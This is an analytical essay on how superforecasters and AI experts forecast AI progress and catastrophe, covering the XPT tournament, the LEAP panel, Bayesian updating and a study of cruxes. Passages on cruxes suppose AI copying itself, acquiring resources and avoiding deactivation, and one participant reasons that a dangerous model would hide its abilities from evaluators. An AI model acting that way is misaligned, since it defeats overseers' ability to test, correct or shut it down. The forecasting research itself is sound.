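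Superforecasters expected less technical progress than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60. The pattern across both fields fits a general distrust of predictions of rapid change better than a tendency to underestimate AI in particular. It could also mean that specialists are too hopeful about their own field, and two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

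### What the Olympiad result should have changed

Suppose a superforecaster is considering two models of AI progress. Their own gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and the experts' gave it 8.6%. Before the result, the superforecaster has 90% credence in their own model and 10% in the experts'. Bayes' rule weights each model by how probable it made the result, so the new credence in the experts' model is:

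(0.10 × 0.086) / (0.10 × 0.086 + 0.90 × 0.023) = 0.0086 / 0.0293 ≈ 29%

Credence in the experts' model has almost tripled, but the superforecaster still prefers their own by 71% to 29%. Both models predicted the result poorly, and Bayes' rule only compares the models under consideration. If the superforecaster had also given 2% credence to a model of much faster progress, one that put the chance of gold at 50%, and had reduced credence in their own model to 88%, the fast model would have 26% after the result, ahead of the experts' 22%. An expert who had considered only slower models would have had just as much reason to look for a faster one.

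The other three results also favoured the experts' model, but they are hard to combine with the first because the four outcomes are correlated. The same advances in language models tend to raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading together. If the results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 and raise credence in the experts' model from 10% to 88%. If they counted as a single observation, with the average probabilities in the table, credence would rise only to 22%. The right figure probably lies between the two, but four results from the same wave of technology aren't enough to determine where.

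None of these calculations involves catastrophe. To get from progress to risk, the superforecaster has to decide how dangerous the world would be under each model. Suppose they put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if their own model of progress is right. Three views of the experts' model are possible:

| Risk if the experts are right about progress | Overall risk before the Olympiad | Overall risk after |
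|---|---|---|
| 2%, because speed makes no difference | 2% | 2% |
| 4%, because faster progress leaves less time to adapt | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 12%, because the experts are also right about the danger | 3% | 4.9% |

Someone's estimate of AI risk rises substantially only if they accept all of the experts' views together. An AI's gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad gives little reason to do that, because it is evidence about how fast AI is progressing, not about whether AI would seek power or escape control.

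The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A positive correlation would have lent support to the more worried forecasters' estimates. But the accuracy measure combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the few people who foresaw the AI results may still have had higher estimates of AI risk.

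### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, which may partly explain their errors. If forecasters learned from the new models how fast AI was progressing, later forecasts should have been more accurate.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most were early in their careers and already expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The survey therefore tests the forecasts of people worried about AI and provides little evidence about superforecasters.

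| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
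| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The 2025 benchmark results were fairly close to what these forecasters expected, except on Cybench. Just before 2025, while the survey was open, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before that announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. This one demonstration seems to have moved forecasts slightly too far, even in a group that already expected fast progress. However, different people may have answered before and after the announcement, so the shift may not only reflect people changing their minds.

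Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which the review counts as having happened. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. This error is more relevant to catastrophic risk than one about a mathematics score. They erred in the other direction on public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

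Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two people can predict the same scores and disagree about what they mean. RE-Bench tasks, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge bodies of code and many jobs running at once. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. They would have learned more from AI systems beating human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. AI passed the human baseline on RE-Bench in 2025, but by the forecasters' own account this gave them little reason to revise their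 views.

### Whether the underestimation continued

The LEAP panel is a better test of whether superforecasters and experts corrected their error, although its experts are different people from the XPT's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Overall, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. The FrontierMath score reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

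Later in 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The experts made these forecasts three years after ChatGPT's release and about a year after the first reasoning models.

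That miss looks larger than it was. A reader of the institute's post noted that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and the 14% forecast for 2026 meant about two. The previous four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes two other weaknesses of benchmarks: leading ones often saturate within two years, and test questions from widely used ones have leaked into training data. A model can then surprise forecasters by scoring well on questions it has already seen, but such a score is weak evidence of what AI can do.

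By spring 2026 forecasters expected much faster progress, but AI was still improving faster than they expected. METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In a LEAP survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the median expert 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on this question, but both medians allowed for less than half an hour of further progress in the remaining seven months.

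In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, scored about 18 months of forecasts by several groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had some stake in the result, because he was also scoring himself and had argued in public for early arrival dates. The finding is more believable because he reports that he too usually underestimated progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. He had also given a 7% chance that by December 2027 AI would solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

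Todd gives two reasons for his early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and at the start of 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

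Both mistakes came from choosing the wrong stretch of the past to extrapolate from, which is the usual difficulty with base rates. A superforecaster could therefore have become more accurate about AI progress without giving more weight to abstract arguments about superintelligence.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects held up better. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there had been none. Businesses adopted AI somewhat faster than forecast. Most people expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. People who expected society to absorb even very capable systems gradually therefore saw AI sales grow faster than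 forecast, but no large change in the economy as a whole.

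## Forecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026

Differences between the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel reflect both changes of mind and changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem over a shorter period by asking its LEAP panel the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026, then comparing each person's two answers. Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's future impact about twice as much as experts did, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. However, the question was about how much AI will matter and did not cover how dangerous it will be.

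### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025. The institute sends its panelists about one survey a month, each with five or six forecasting questions, and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute looked for people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, economists who study new technology and staff at well-known think tanks. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had actively participated in the institute's earlier research.

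Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. The institute recruited them through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of superforecasters and sells their forecasts. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three LEAP surveys, about twice as long as the median expert and three times as long as the median member of the public. The institute pays panelists for each survey and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good written rationales.

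Experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the people the institute set out to survey, but 28% of those who responded. The institute defined such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. When it weighted these respondents to match their share of the original list, the panel's overall forecasts hardly changed, so their overrepresentation doesn't explain LEAP's early results. But the first three surveys were about AI's progress and adoption, and people with these ties might differ from other experts much more on catastrophe.

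### Where the groups differed in 2025

The first three surveys included 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Superforecasters' and experts' answers did not differ significantly on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. One of the largest differences was over self-driving cars, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 and the median superforecaster expected to provide 8%. Superforecasters expected more progress than experts only on drug discovery. They predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts predicted 25%.

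As groups, economists, computer scientists, company employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, although individual experts disagreed widely.

The written rationales suggest that people within the same group also differed in whether they reasoned from base rates or from arguments. One question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Many respondents with low estimates pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those with high estimates mostly ignored this record or argued that AI had changed the situation. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts, so being a superforecaster was a poor guide to whether someone relied on the historical record.

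The experts' median was 20% by the end of 2030. A constant rate of one solution every 25 years also gives about 20% over the five and a half years to that date, although the question required AI to have played a part. The respondents with high estimates relied on more than abstract argument. They often cited a concrete claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, though the skeptics had reason to discount a chief executive's optimism.

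### A question about the panel's own opinions

The institute misreported one result from the first survey. The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of that year. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's paper originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

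Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. They expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) ≈ 36%

The institute scored answers by their squared error, which makes 36% the best answer for this expert. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. An expert who misread the question and gave their own probability would have answered 23%.

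Some respondents probably did misread the question, because it and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, wrote that he had made this mistake himself. titotal concludes that nobody can now be sure which question the respondents were answering. A commenter on the article also pointed out that even the slow-progress scenario included household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less had no lower option to choose.

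In late 2025 the institute corrected the paper's wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended asking about the panel's opinion because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. titotal agreed that this justified including some questions of this kind, but would also have asked for the probability directly. Karger added that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings because each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

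### The Technological Richter Scale

The question the institute repeated in 2026 avoids this problem because forecasters give probabilities directly. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge* to rank technologies by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up represents a much larger impact than the one before.

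| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Panelists divided 100% among levels 5 to 10 according to how likely they thought AI was to reach each one by the end of 2040. A panelist's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Someone certain of level 8 has an expected level of 8, and so does someone who gives 50% each to levels 7 and 9.

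The institute first asked this in Wave 1, in summer 2025, and asked it again in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, and made the same comparison for the public:

| Average expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
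| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

By spring 2026 the superforecasters' estimates had risen to about where the experts' estimates had started. Both groups raised their estimates, but the gap narrowed because the superforecasters raised theirs more. In the XPT, the gap over extinction had narrowed because the experts lowered their estimates.

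In Wave 1, the largest share of superforecasters (38%) thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely level. In Wave 8, the largest share (43%) chose "technology of the century". Among the matched experts, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

Most of this movement was towards comparing AI with electricity rather than something greater. Across all the experts who answered each survey, the average probability of level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%, while that of level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%. These averages include people who answered only one survey, so they are less reliable than the matched figures.

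### How much of the change was real

Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Among the 264 matched panelists, 15% (about 40 people) raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. Some had presumably changed their minds, but others may have held the same view and divided up their 100% differently after nine months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real updates from such noise. Two surveys are not enough to do this, but a third would show whether the people who moved stayed near their new answers or drifted back.

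The spread of individual changes gives a rough idea of how far chance could have moved the averages. If the changes followed a bell curve, with 15% above one point and 11% below minus one, their standard deviation would be about 0.9. At most 60 of the 264 people were superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts. The standard error, which measures how much an average tends to vary by chance, would be about 0.12 for the superforecasters and 0.06 for the experts. Both averages rose by more than three times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either rise.

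It is less certain that the gap narrowed than that both groups raised their estimates. The superforecasters' rise was 0.19 larger than the experts', with a standard error of about 0.13. If both groups had changed by the same amount, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in seven. This calculation assumes that individual changes were equally spread out in both groups, so it is only a rough guide.

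If the convergence was real, the disposition hypothesis could explain it, because it predicts that people who distrust abstract argument will respond more to working systems. But in the XPT, superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress more than experts had, so they had more to correct, whatever they thought of abstract argument. They may also have followed the news more closely, given how much time they spent on the surveys.

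The forecasters may also have deferred to each other. The institute publishes its results, and panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. A superforecaster who learned that the experts expected a larger impact might have moved towards them without seeing any new evidence about AI. But if the two groups had only been deferring to each other, the experts should have lowered their estimates, and they raised them.

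The public's average rose by only 0.07, even though the public started lowest and ordinary people were using the new AI systems too. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Concrete evidence evidently doesn't influence everyone who starts with a low estimate, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. It may mostly influence people who follow the field closely enough to notice what has changed, or who regularly revise their forecasts.

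### Superforecasters' earlier dates

In its November and December 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute still found that experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts on two prominent questions about AI's abilities.

One was about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined this time as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

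- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

In a footnote in the same summary, the question is instead when AI will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder to meet than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile, so respondents who had it in mind would have given later dates.

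The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. Both groups gave a median probability of 80%. The median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Because these years assume that the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). On the same assumption, the experts were 75% confident that it would happen by 2065. If we interpolate between the two dates, their overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians, but they show that "AGI by 2050" overstates what the experts expected.

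This question also depends on the panel's own opinions, although it at least asks for a probability. A respondent who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other panelists will be slow to admit it should give a later year.

The other question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's time-horizon test. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

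Both specialist groups seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, the experts more so than the superforecasters. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implied growth by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months. They expected growth from there to eight hours, a factor of about 2.4, to take up to four more years. The superforecasters expected similar growth to take up to two years.

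Forecasters can expect AI to pass a benchmark early without being impressed by AI. In Wave 5, which the institute published in February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early win because of how the test worked. ForecastBench compares AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024 and includes many questions on weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps a great deal. It also tests many systems every two weeks, so one could eventually beat the human score by luck.

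Good Judgment has a commercial interest in showing that human forecasters remain valuable, but it quotes the superforecasters' own rationales, and its point also applies to other benchmarks. METR's time horizon and ForecastBench both produce a series of scores that forecasters can extrapolate. A superforecaster could therefore give an early date for a milestone on either without becoming more willing to trust a theoretical argument about where AI will lead.

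### Impact and danger

Even a large change in someone's estimate of catastrophe would barely change their expected level on the Technological Richter Scale, which measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad. Suppose a superforecaster raises that estimate from 2% to 5%, counts a catastrophe as level 10, and takes the extra three percentage points from level 8. Their expected level rises by 0.03 × 2, or 0.06, less than a sixth of the rise that the superforecasters reported. The reported rise could therefore have happened whether their estimates of catastrophe changed considerably or not at all.

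Superforecasters were also more optimistic than experts about AI's effects. In Wave 8, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. About half of superforecasters and more than two-thirds of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Someone can expect AI to be as important as electricity and also expect it to do more good than harm, as most people would say electricity has.

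The comparison is also limited because it started late. When the first LEAP survey opened, the public had been using ChatGPT for two and a half years, and reasoning models had been available since the previous year. Superforecasters and experts already agreed on most questions. If working language models had brought the two groups' estimates closer, much of that change could have happened before LEAP began, and the nine months of later answers would not show it.

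LEAP also doesn't identify anyone as an argument-driven forecaster. It chooses experts for their standing in a field, and an economist on the panel may distrust speculative arguments as much as any superforecaster. The institute does record which experts have ties to effective altruism, which is the closest thing to a marker, and it could compare how their answers changed with how the other experts' did. If the disposition hypothesis is right, the experts with ties should have changed their answers less.

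No published study appears to have repeated the XPT's questions about AI catastrophe with all the tournament's participants since ChatGPT's release. LEAP may offer a partial substitute, because superforecasters are a small group and some of its 60 may also have taken part in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about AI catastrophe in Wave 9, so it could compare any repeat participants' answers with their answers from 2022.

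## What skeptics and concerned experts said would change their minds

LEAP's superforecasters came to expect a larger impact from AI, but they weren't asked what would make them more worried about it. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a smaller group that question in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The skeptics mostly named signs that AI was dangerous, such as systems that seek power or cause large numbers of deaths, rather than signs that it was capable, such as solving hard mathematics problems, which would hardly have changed their minds.

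### Eight weeks of structured argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a study of 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and written good rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and experts are in general. The useful results are how the participants' estimates changed and why.

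XPT participants had complained of slow replies and stubborn teams. This time the institute asked the skeptics to read essays on the case for AI risk, and most also attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

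At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and the skeptics knew that the concerned participants thought AI systems would be hard to align with their developers' intentions. But a reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that survival also requires many things to go right. Some participants still felt misunderstood, but poor discussion explains the disagreement less convincingly here than in the XPT.

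Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the AI study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

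### Why the estimates moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, leaves fewer than a million people or almost no economy.

| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
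| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned participants lowered their estimates. In log-odds, it fell from 5.8 to 5.3, but the concerned participants accounted for about 60% of that change. It isn't clear that the skeptics became more worried, because their median rose while their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged and one corrected a typing error.

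Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. A fourth had been reasoning from what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found that record less bleak than they had thought. A fifth gave more weight to futures in which AI takes control without killing everyone, and the sixth gave no reason.

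These updates don't fit the simplest version of the disposition hypothesis, under which argument-driven forecasters should not have changed their estimates. The concerned participants may have expected something like GPT-4, but some hadn't expected governments to take it so seriously. One also changed their estimate because of a base rate.

The skeptics' reasons were more varied. One raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period in which AI systems control more and more but are not yet clearly superior to humans. Another went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become too useful to restrict. A third raised their estimate after learning how worried some of AI's developers were, and after noticing that the question covered a collapse that led to extinction only later. One skeptic lowered their estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% after working through a series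 of questions based on Carlsmith's argument, which gave a figure about a hundredth of their existing estimate.

Another skeptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Their forecast was therefore already too low, so they multiplied it by ten. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic who expects little to change their mind may therefore be consistent rather than stubborn. Someone at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

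### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most about events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The institute calculated what that estimate would have to be if the event didn't happen.

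Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two possibilities have to average out to 20%:

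(0.35 × 28%) + (0.65 × 15.7%) ≈ 20%

The size of each change is its Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an old estimate *p* and a new estimate *q*, this is:

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, the change to 28% scores 0.00797 and the change to 15.7% scores 0.00266. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217 for Alice, so this crux gives her about 2% of the maximum.

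A crux that would change an estimate more can still be worth less if it is unlikely. Suppose another event would triple Alice's estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Its value is about 0.8% of the maximum, less than half that of the first crux.

Value of discrimination applies the same idea to a pair of people. It is how far they disagree now, minus how far they expect to disagree once they know the answer to a question. The value is positive if they expect the answer to bring them closer and negative if they expect it to push them apart.

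No crux had much value by either measure. Participants' own best cruxes had a median value of 5.3% of the maximum on the concerned side and 9.5% among the skeptics. For the skeptics as a group, the best single crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030, at only 1.15%, and no other crux reached 1%.

### What evaluators might find

The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was about tests for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could do three things: make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The institute paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, and this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions.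 The next best crux came first for only seven pairs.

Even so, the median pair expected it to remove only about 5% of their disagreement. That pair shows how the measure works:

| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
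| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The institute combined the two chances using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then (0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2), or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. If evaluators find the abilities, this pair will disagree more, because the concerned participant's estimate will rise much further. They are likely to move closer only if evaluators find nothing, and only because the concerned participant will worry less.

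Dangerous findings would bring the groups closer in log-odds but move them further apart in percentage points. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% and the median concerned participant from 22.9% to 30.5%, which would cut the log-odds gap from 5.7 to 3.8. The skeptics' 1% is uncertain, because an appendix to the institute's report gives 0.25% instead, which is also the median from the ten-minute version of the question. With that figure, the log-odds gap would shrink only to about 5.2.

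The medians also don't show the large differences within each group. Two skeptics would raise their estimates to 5%, one of them from 0.02%, while two others wouldn't change theirs. Five concerned participants would raise theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points. Another would go from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the tests would probably not reveal its abilities to the testers, so a model that did reveal them would most likely be aligned.

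The two sides may also disagree about whether the crux has come true, even after an announcement that a model has passed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked whether "avoiding deactivation" could just mean running several copies that restart each other, or would require breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Some skeptics gave the crux a fairly high probability because they thought a model might pass if the criteria were interpreted loosely.

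### Capabilities compared with harms

The cruxes can also be compared with what has happened since 2023. These are group medians, so the figures in a row don't necessarily come from the same people:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance | Skeptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned side's chance | Concerned side's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
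| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 65% | 25% / 16% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 33% | 26% / 21% |
| US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 17% | 32% / 22% |
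| AI sways a democratic election without being told to | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% | 2% | 20% / 20.9% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |

AI has already achieved the first of these by solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of those on the list. The skeptics had thought this more likely than the concerned participants did, and the median skeptic expected to learn nothing about AI risk from it. AI has also come close to the forecasting crux by matching superforecasters on ForecastBench. The crux requires AI to beat a team of superforecasters on a mixed set of 100 questions, half of which lack long series of past data. Meeting it would raise the skeptics' median risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

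The events that would move the skeptics most are much more alarming. The crux about sudden mass harm requires more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, while an event that killed 50 people would count under LEAP's question about smaller harms. A serious AI accident could therefore fall far below the crux's threshold.

Public concern was also far below the level in one crux, which asked whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem at the start of 2030. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 found that about 0.6% named computers or technology. Even if concern reached 15%, the skeptics' median estimate of AI risk would be 0.13%, compared with 0.12% if it didn't.

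A second study by the institute found a similar preference for evidence of harm. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative each one would be. (One of the eight had a comparable forecasting record but not the official title.) The researchers then compared some of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites:

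| Question | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights or access to services | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI system that sought power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
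| Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |

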